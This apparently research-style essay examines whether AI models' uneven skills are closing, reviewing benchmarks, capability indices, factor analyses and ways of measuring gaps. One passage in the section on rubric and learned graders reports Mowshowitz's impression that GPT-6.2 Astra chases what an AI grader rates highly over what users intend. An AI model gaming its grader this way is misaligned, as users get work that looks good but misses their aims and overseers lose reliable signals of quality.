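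Tests of how well models judge research proposals have to rely on human judgments for the correct answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were highly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Even on these relatively clear cases, they estimate that another researcher would agree about which proposal was better only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents, scored close to chance.

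Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it (Wang's post, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

These results fit the verification account well, but they are not strong evidence of a trend. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the rerun can't show that models are getting worse, and three months is a short time for them to improve. Fable 5 also scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which is much closer to the researchers' score. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable used very little text for thinking and apparently had no web search. More effort might raise both scores.

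Ten minutes per proposal is still very slow for reinforcement learning. A program can mark a sum almost instantly, but each of TASTE's answers takes the time of several experts. The answers are usable as a test, and a developer could in principle train a model on verdicts like these, but producing millions of them would be far too expensive.

Other tests show that models are better at some parts of research judgment than others. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite broader analyses that put AI's "experimental research taste" above a human expert baseline. That would fit the verification account, since an experiment's result can show who chose well. In their own test, they compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions, which supports Hassabis's remark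 that choosing the question is the harder part.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, proposals were scored on how closely they resembled what researchers actually did, so a good idea that nobody tried would count as a miss.

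The gap in judgment matters for safety. Baig and colleagues built their test because developers may need to automate safety research to keep up with automated AI development. Toner argues that if all skills rose together, it might make sense to wait for better models before trying to automate that research. If they don't, people who want AI to be good at safety research should push for that now, in the hope that it becomes one of the strong skills.

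### Graders for work without a right answer

The usual reply is that reinforcement learning needs only a score, not a right answer. With a rubric-based reward, experts or another model write a list of criteria for each task. The criteria for a conference plan might be that it stays within budget, leaves time between sessions and includes a fallback if the caterer cancels. A grader model reads the plan and marks each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. A learned grader works without a list, because developers have trained it to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

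Either way, nobody has to hold the conference. The model's attempt is a document, and developers can have it write as many as they like. Karpathy suggests that a council of language models could judge writing this way, and he thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent.

But the grader has to distinguish good work from bad, which is the ability TASTE measures. Suppose a grader agrees with experts 60% of the time. Over 1,000 comparisons, it rewards the better answer 600 times and the worse one 400 times. If its mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out and the model still improves, though slowly, but if they follow a pattern, the model learns it. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of such a pattern. When two proposals addressed the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answered it. A model trained with a grader that has this bias would learn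 to write proposals that answer the question well, whether or not they were worth pursuing.

Something similar may already have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz wrote that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is his impression of the finished model, and he may be wrong about the cause, but one would expect this failure if developers had relied heavily on such graders.

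Rubrics also cover only what their writers thought of. A rubric for the literature course that Claude Fable 5.2 built for Mollick could have asked for accurate dates, working links and a complete reading list, and the joyless first version might have earned full marks. Sometimes nobody yet knows the right verdict. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is hard to turn into a task with a numerical score.

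None of this shows that AI can never learn judgment. Coey points out that AI has made steady progress in matching people at recognising faces, producing language and working out what others are thinking, all abilities that evolution rewarded in humans. Taste in science plausibly has the same origin, so he sees no reason to treat it as an exception, and he suggests that AI might take longer to master selling business software than physics. AI's judgment also seems to be improving. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic compared next steps in real research sessions and found that Claude Opus 4.7's suggestion was judged better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Those figures are second-hand, and they would be weaker evidence if another model did the judging.

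Whether graders can even out the profile depends mostly on transfer, which Shu and Wei leave open. If practising with rubrics on conference plans and legal memos also made a model better at choosing research questions, many weak skills could improve together, including some without rubrics of their own. If it didn't, developers would need new rubrics for each kind of work, and would start with the work that pays. A fair test would be to train a model with rubrics in some fields and then ask experts to judge its work in others, without telling them which version of the model produced it.

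## The view that skills fill in only where developers train them

Even if practice in one field did little for skills in others, developers could still even out a model's skills by training each weak one separately. On this third view, a weak skill can catch up only if somebody decides to work on it. Karpathy's suspicion about GPT-4's chess fits this view, and so does Mechanize's business of building a new training environment for each failure.

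Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

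Training has produced AI systems with narrow skills and others with broad ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained mainly to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

When Google released Gemini 3, it published scores that put the model ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks. A single improvement could have raised all nineteen scores, or Google could have made a separate improvement for each. The published scores fit either explanation. A twentieth test that nobody at Google had prepared for might show which is right, because the new model should do much better on it only if a single improvement raised the other scores.

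In the deep world, the company in the ten-task example would see its model learn the two missing tasks through general improvement, even if no developer had heard of them. In the contingent world, the company would have to wait until a developer thought those tasks were worth training. According to Epoch AI's essay, there is probably no limit in principle to how many skills developers can add this way, but progress in a contingent world is likely to stay broad only while growth and investment fund it.

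### Many tests, one number

Much of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general ranking that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the formula behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and one unit below it scores 12%.

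A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, relying on models scored on several tests. If a model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test must be harder, and Epoch can then compare a later model scored only on the new test with an earlier model scored only on the old one. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 tests in this way, although they had only about a fifth of the possible scores. The index now uses 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's overview. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

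The formula gives each model a single capability number. Ho and colleagues chose this for simplicity and accept that no single number captures what a model can do. (A later variant, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, uses four.) Still, on tests with more than 40 scores, the single number explained an average of 81% of the variation. But some of the errors had a pattern. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and several fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

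The index is much less useful for finding a weakness that all models share. If every model were terrible at planning conferences, the fitting would give a conference-planning test a very high difficulty and barely change any model's capability score. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, but it scales them to the same level as the general index. They can therefore show that one model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level, but not that models in general are better at mathematics than at software.

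### One large component and some "Claudiness"

The index assumes a single dimension, whereas principal component analysis looks for dimensions without assuming how many there are. It takes a table of models and their test scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

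When Epoch AI applied this to the data behind its index, the first component captured about half the variance. All the tests had positive and fairly similar weights in it, so a model that did well on graduate-level science questions also tended to do well at repairing software. This component is the "general capability" in the essay's title.

The second component was barely larger than one would expect from random data. It had positive weights on tests of agents that operate computers, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the essay's author said of it, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

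Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the benefits of Anthropic's work seem to have spread only partly to other skills. It suggests that developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, but concedes that such training could transfer very well. The spending is evidence of what developers believe about transfer, though they may also be buying the data because it is the fastest way to please a particular customer.

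Half may also be too high a figure for the first component. Most models have not taken every test, so Epoch filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the models look more uniform than they are.

### Models released years apart

A separate study by Epoch AI compared tests in pairs to see whether models that rank high on one also rank high on the other. A rank correlation of 1 means both tests put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

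Correlations like these can mislead when the models come from different years. Suppose developers release three models a year for three years, and each model takes a coding test and a map-reading test.

| Year | Coding scores of the three models | Map-reading scores of the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10, 20, 30 | 30, 20, 10 |
| 2024 | 40, 50, 60 | 60, 50, 40 |
| 2026 | 70, 80, 90 | 90, 80, 70 |

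Within any one year, the better a model is at coding, the worse it is at reading maps, with a correlation of −1. Across all nine models, the correlation is +0.80, because every model from a later year beats every model from an earlier year at both skills. Someone who saw only the second figure would miss that a developer in any given year had to trade one skill for the other.

Epoch points out this problem itself. METR's time horizon scores cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

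Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general factor is due to release dates. He took nineteen models with scores on five well-known tests and subtracted from each score the part that the release date predicted. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the tests stayed positive. So models that are ahead of their time at one thing tend to be ahead at others too, unlike the models in the table. (Both shares are well above Epoch's half, probably because five academic tests are less varied than Epoch's collection.)

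Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to release reasoning models, it explained 64%. One would expect such a fall if developers had moved from scaling everything to training particular skills, but Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm it. The fall could also have occurred because some of these tests were nearly saturated by then, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with one another.

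### One factor or three

Psychologists use a related technique, factor analysis, to work out which abilities explain people's test scores. Researchers who have applied it to language models disagree about how many factors there are.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied how 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, performed on 27 tasks. They found that three factors explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so a single change to the training may improve one ability and weaken another.

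A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They expected four group factors under a general one, but found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and one weaker factor for knowledge and reading. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac warn that their figure may be too high because their tests were rather similar. None measured spatial ability, for instance, which is a standard part of human intelligence testing.

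In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspects that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. The models in these samples range from very small to very large, a variation with no counterpart among people, and the large ones do better at nearly everything.

I don't think Kearns's point shows that the general factor is an illusion. If making a model larger improves all of its skills, developers have one way to improve everything, as they would in the deep world. But the larger models learned from web text, which contains a little of everything, so a large amount of coding practice might not have the same broad effect.

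The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with a rival method for measuring AI capabilities, blames the disagreement on factor analysis. The method detects an ability only if the tested models differ in it. When every model in a generation has a skill, or none does, the scores don't vary and no factor appears. This causes little trouble with people, because the structure of human abilities is very stable, but the population of AI models changes constantly. The method also needs a wide variety of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling theirs, whereas Epoch's component analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

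These are good objections. The team adds a weaker one, that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their profiles are jagged. The two beliefs are compatible because a factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how skills differ within a single model. The team's own example shows this. If every model lacked the same skill, factor analysis would miss it completely, but every model's profile would still be jagged.

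### Rising together without catching up

The same distinction matters for whether weak skills catch up. Suppose three generations of a model score 20, 40 and 80 in coding, on a scale with no maximum. Here are three things that could happen to its planning.

| | First generation | Second | Third | Gap to coding, first to third | Correlation with coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning falls behind | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 to 40 | 1 |
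| Planning keeps its distance | 10 | 30 | 70 | 10 to 10 | 1 |
| Planning catches up | 0 | 25 | 75 | 20 to 5 | 1 |

The correlation is perfect in every row, and a single component would explain all of the variance. A correlation measures whether two scores move together, not how far apart they are or how fast each one rises. The factor studies therefore cannot show that the gaps between skills are narrowing, however strong the factor they find.

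Skills could therefore stay jagged permanently in the deep world if the one underlying ability raised coding much faster than planning, so a deep world alone would not be enough for Aschenbrenner's forecast. Skills could also become quite even in a contingent world, if developers spent their money on whatever their models did worst.

### The shape of the profile

Evidence about the gaps has to come from studies that compare skills within a model. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. They collected about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question demands of each mental capability. They then used each model's right and wrong answers to estimate how much demand it could handle on each of eight capabilities.

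The six models had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (knowing that something out of sight still exists). On the study's logarithmic scale, factual knowledge averaged 5.6 and object permanence averaged 0.3. The models' overall levels differed much less, from about 2.6 to 3.7.

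Planning was a weak skill in the other models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, scored 4.25 on it, while the next best model scored 2.37. Its knowledge and language were only a little better than theirs, and object permanence remained among its weakest areas. This pattern fits the contingent view because customers need agents that can plan, although Prunty and colleagues had no information about what Google trained for.

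These profiles are limited evidence about jaggedness. Prunty and colleagues defined the demand levels separately for each capability, so a score of 4 in planning doesn't equal a score of 4 in language. No people took the tests, and they might also find the object questions harder. Comparing models is safer than comparing skills. But the OpenAI models in the sample were all small or older, and a profile shape they share with Google's models could come from a common underlying ability or from developers training on similar text for similar customers.

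In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared only two skills but many more models. Across 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified correlated at 0.72 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of this correlation must come from release dates, which Amin did not control for.

The differences between developers are more informative. Each extra point in coding came with 1.15 extra points in science among Google's models, but only 0.23 among DeepSeek's. If one ability drove both scores, these rates should be similar, at least away from the top of the scale. Models from the same developer sometimes diverged too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower in science than its coding score predicted, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher.

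Training priorities may not be the whole explanation. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more computation for thinking, without retraining it, shifted its balance almost 8 points towards science. That shift is about the size of a typical error in Amin's predictions, so some of the apparent differences in training could be differences in how the developers ran the tests. Amin also based the rates on only four to ten releases from each developer.

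### Tests that nobody trained for

Epoch AI's essay suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow general capability. It mentions two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make it look more likely than it is that skills improve only where developers train them.

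Several studies from 2026 come close to such a test. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) examines whether models can write a tree-structured expression as a line of text and then recover its structure, a skill few customers ask for. Scores on the recovery step correlated at 0.82 to 0.95 with scores on established tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge. On its face, this is what we would expect in the deep world. But the comparison covered only seven to ten models, most of them open, and if these differed mainly in size, Kearns's objection applies here too.

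*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already ruled out. Scores rose with general capability, but the tests also measured something that standard benchmarks did not. The best models matched or beat people when the game was in text, and many did much worse when it was in pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 with an accompanying text description that added no new information, so its skill at the game had not fully carried over from one format to the other. However, the three tests are famous and the models' training data surely includes descriptions of them, so they are unusual only as tasks for a model to perform.

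*GBQA* (2026) tests whether models can find bugs in games by exploring them. This is close to ordinary software work, except that nobody tells the model what is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 80 to 81% on SWE-bench Verified, but 48%, 33% and 23% on the games. All three developers may have trained for the kind of repair work in SWE-bench Verified, with only some of that training helping with exploration. Alternatively, SWE-bench Verified may have stopped showing real differences in coding ability. Amin's data make the second explanation quite plausible, because the top five models in coding were within 1.3 points of one another while their science scores spanned 9 points.

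All of these studies compare finished models, which differ in many ways at once. Training a model on one skill and measuring its others is a more direct test. *daVinci-Env* (2026) did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, using only software engineering tasks. The smaller version gained more than 29 points on a test of writing short programs. Both versions also improved on three mathematics tests, although the training included no specifically mathematical material. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, they gained only 1.4 and 2.9 points.

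This measures the transfer that Shu and Wei's theorem leaves open, and the result falls between the two worlds. Practice on software problems improved mathematics, which also requires step-by-step work, but did little for knowledge of facts. The gains in mathematics may overstate the transfer, because the starting models had only been pretrained, and almost any kind of practice might have taught them to use mathematics they had already picked up. A developer who relied on this kind of transfer would get some improvement in closely related skills without training them directly, but would still have to train the more distant ones.

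## How to measure whether the gap is closing

The smaller Qwen2.5 model gained more than 29 points in programming and less than 3 in factual recall, but a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so these gains don't mean that its programming improved ten times as much. Determining whether a weak skill is catching up requires a common unit for both skills, and the answer can depend on which unit is used.

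### Scores in human units

A team at Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposes using the differences between people as the unit. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average:

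z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of +1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average, ahead of about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve. Some models are so far above people on some tasks that a single score would swamp all the others, so the next step clips each score at a limit C, for example 3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

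J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ − z̄′)² ]

The trend from one generation t to the next is the difference between their indices:

ΔJ = J(t) − J(t−1)

If ΔJ is negative, the newer model's skills are more even than the older model's. J doesn't depend on overall ability, so a model that was equally bad at everything would have a J of 0, as would one that was equally superhuman at everything.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest of 15 questions for strong high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind coloured grids.

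| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 of 15 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | +0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are 3.01 apart, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, so its J is 0.91, and ΔJ is about −0.60. Both z-scores rose, but the score on the weaker task rose five times as much.

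Morris and colleagues offer this example, which seems to favor Aschenbrenner's side, only to illustrate the method, and they leave measuring real models to later research. Two tasks are far too few. If we added a third on which both models were two standard deviations below people, J would rise slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76, so one unfixed weakness would reverse the conclusion.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores are relative to contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores are relative to a more ordinary group. Most adults would get almost nothing right on AIME, so if the mathematics scores were relative to them, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics and J would fall from 2.01 to 1.26.

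The proposal does not specify which tasks belong in the profile. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities have only ten to twenty headings, which keeps the profile readable, but nobody has shown that a model with good scores on them does well at practical work. Lists of practical skills are closer to the work people do in jobs, but one has about 14,000 entries. Despite their length, lists of practical skills are the relevant kind for counting copies of a model as workers.

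Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last. They call it a structural property of current methods, citing research on abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow and on blind spots in neural networks. That research is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that a known gap will stay open. They also acknowledge that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning to remove its relative weaknesses. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect this same loop.

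They suggest that very jagged systems will tend to complement workers, whereas smooth ones may have little effect on employment until they become good and cheap enough to replace people wholesale. J alone can't show when that point arrives, so the lowest score in the profile is more useful. In the example, it rose from −1.02 to +0.47, which means the newer model was above the human average on both tests. The fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 doesn't show this.

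### Scores that run out of room

A perfect score on AIME gives a z of +2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives +1.57. Any model that saturates both tests therefore has a J of about 0.47, whether it is modestly good at mathematics or can prove famous conjectures.

This ceiling was already affecting the comparison between the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had room to gain only 0.51 in mathematics but 2.59 on the puzzles. If its successor had solved every AIME problem and made no progress on the puzzles, J would have risen only from 1.50 to 1.76. A model that improved a lot at both was almost certain to look smoother.

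Clipping creates a second ceiling. With C set at 3, a model that is 4 standard deviations above people in one skill and 40 above them in another gets a 3 for both, and a J of 0. This may not matter for counting workers, since both skills are well beyond human level, but it hides whether the weaker skill has caught up with the stronger one. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention a measure based on medians as an alternative, but changing the formula can't recover progress that the test didn't measure.

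When a test saturates, researchers can switch to a harder one, but they then have to join the two series of scores. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tries this with six models that had taken both MMLU, a long-established test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. It fits a line that predicts the MMLU-Pro scores from the MMLU scores. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences between models are the same size on both tests.

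The slope was 1.31 with plain percentages, 1.98 with their logarithms, and 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. So the new test either preserves the differences between models or nearly doubles them, depending on the scale, and the data do not show which scale is right. The slope also comes from only six models, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23.

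### Gap, ratio and lag

Time horizons avoid some of these problems. They have no maximum score, although the longest task in a set limits how long a horizon it can measure, and they put different skills in the same unit, minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software and reasoning, doubling every two to six months. It reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that relies on vision.

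In a simplified example, a strong skill has a horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every 4 months, and a weak skill has a horizon of 1 minute that could double every 4 months or every 2 months.

| Months from now | Strong skill (minutes) | Weak skill, same pace | Weak skill, twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 800 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 | 6,400 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 26.6 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

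If both horizons keep doubling every 4 months, the strong one stays 100 times as long as the weak one, but the difference between them grows from 99 minutes to 6,336 in two years. The lag is the time the weak skill needs to reach the strong skill's current level. It stays at 26.6 months, because growing a hundredfold takes log₂(100), or 6.64, doublings. Someone could therefore correctly report no change in the gap using the ratio or the lag, or a 64-fold increase using the difference in minutes.

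At twice the pace, the weak skill catches up after 26.6 months, when both horizons are about 10,000 minutes, or roughly four working weeks. The lag starts at 13.3 months, half as long as before, and shrinks by half a month every month. The gap in minutes, however, widens until about month 23, so a plot of minutes would show the weak skill falling further behind for most of the period. That gap peaks at 2,500 minutes and closes over the last four months.

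It may also be a mistake to wait for the weak skill to catch up, since it could become good enough for a job before then. Even at the same pace, the weak skill reaches a horizon of 40 hours after about 45 months. It would still be 100 times behind the strong skill, but that would no longer matter for a job that required only week-long tasks. METR expects lasting differences of this size. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude.

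The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticizes the practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and then doing arithmetic on them to find speed-ups and turning points. It is safer to compare the dates when models first reach a fixed standard, such as the average adult's score. If a model first beats the average adult at mathematics in one year and at reading maps three years later, the lag is three years. This lag is the same on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, including percentages and logarithms. A test's ceiling doesn't affect it either, provided the ceiling is above the average adult's score.

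However, a lag can't be measured until the weak skill catches up. For a skill that is still behind, we know only a minimum lag, which grows every month. Averaging only the completed lags would favor skills that caught up quickly and leave out those still behind, making catching up look faster and more certain than it is.

Revising the task set can change how fast even a time horizon appears to grow. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the original and revised versions of its task set. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a horizon that doubled every 4 months on the old tasks would double about every 3.3 months on the new ones. If only the strong skill's test were revised this way, the weak skill would seem to fall behind although the models themselves had not changed.

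Separating the effect of scale from the effect of time is harder still. Costa assembled records for 62 models up to August 2026 and found only seven with both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute. Developers publish less about their leading models, and none of the open models in his sample has a METR horizon. Researchers can chart a skill against release dates fairly easily, but they have little public data to chart it against training compute.

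### Which weaknesses get a test

A good formula is little use if the tests are a biased sample of skills. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, is an extreme case because its builders tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). When they released the exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1%. By 12 February 2026, the best score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026).

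Much of that rise is real, but this kind of selection can make scores rise even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly half the time, at random. The builders throw out the 500 or so that it gets right, so its score on the remaining questions is zero. If the same model answers those questions again, it will get about half of them right. The effect on the real exam was probably much smaller, because most of its questions were too hard for the models of the time. Still, any test built from a model's failures will make the skill look weaker at the start than it was, and its later progress look faster.

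Developers then add to the effect by working on whatever weaknesses the tests expose. *The Shape of AI* uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem holding back a whole technical system. Mollick thinks AI companies concentrate on these problems, as they did with mathematics once it became an obvious barrier. His other example is presentations. Models had been able to summarise a book for over a year, but they had to write slides as computer code, and the slides were dull. Once Google's image generator was good enough, the company's NotebookLM application could draw each slide as a picture, and the weakness largely went away.

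Models will therefore tend to have caught up quickly on weaknesses listed in 2024, because developers have had two years to work on them. They will fail the items on a list made this month, because those items were chosen for being ones that models fail. Epoch AI explains in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that tests can no longer rely on short, text-only problems that are easy to grade and that experts solve better than models. It recommends giving up at least one of those features to find places where models still struggle. This is sensible advice for building a useful test, but a series of tests designed this way can't show whether weaknesses in general are becoming rarer.

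This may explain why Coey, writing about three months after the DeepMind proposal, concluded that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, even though J had fallen in the only worked example. Both findings could be true of the same models, because J compares the same two tasks each time, while Coey looks at the worst performance anyone can find on any task. The more tasks people try, the worse that result is likely to be. Coey's best case also has no upper limit, whereas the maximum AIME score is 15.

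The available tests also leave out some weaknesses. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that AI benchmarks lean heavily towards abilities that models have already mastered. They list abilities that go largely unmeasured, such as lifelong learning, remembering particular events, and judging one's own thinking. They say these abilities are hard to infer from behaviour alone, and that models have therefore had little chance to learn them. If they are right, an average over existing tests will make a model's abilities look more even than they are.

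Old tests, meanwhile, drop out of use. In Krakauer's table of 39 models, the early ones have no scores on tests that did not exist yet, and the late ones often have none on older tests that developers no longer report. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab met the same problem in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), where only 6% of the possible scores were available. People seem to beat every AI model on one of the index's four groups of skills, answering older kinds of quiz question, but that comparison lacks any leading model's scores on the eight tests that best define the group. The newest models to take those tests were from mid-2024, and most of those already scored around 90%.

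Researchers would get a fairer sample by choosing the tasks before looking at how models do on them. They could draw work activities at random from an official list of occupations, test models and people on the same ones, and keep the set fixed for several years. That would be expensive. The researchers would also have to keep the tasks private, because developers might train for them.

### Ten domains, two models

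*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than most to choosing its skills in advance. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. It leaves out physical skills and divides the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. A total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult in all ten. The paper scores one model from 2023 and one from 2025.

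| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The standard deviation of the ten scores is 2.7 for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5, so the profile became slightly more uneven while the total doubled. (This is not the same as J, because the scores are not in units of human variation.) But the standard deviation divided by the model's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.55. Whether the gap is closing again depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

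The increase in the standard deviation comes entirely from one domain, long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from new experience. Both models scored zero on it because they stop learning when training ends. Without that domain, the standard deviation is practically unchanged, at 2.7 for GPT-4 and 2.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5 gained 7, 4 and 6 points in the other three domains where GPT-4 scored zero, but it also improved in the domains where GPT-4 was strong.

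The scores stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so GPT-5's 10 in mathematics is the maximum score. This cap works for judging whether a model has reached human level, but it understates how far ahead the strong skills are. If all ten domains reached 10, the spread would be zero even if the model were far above that level in some domains and barely at it in others.

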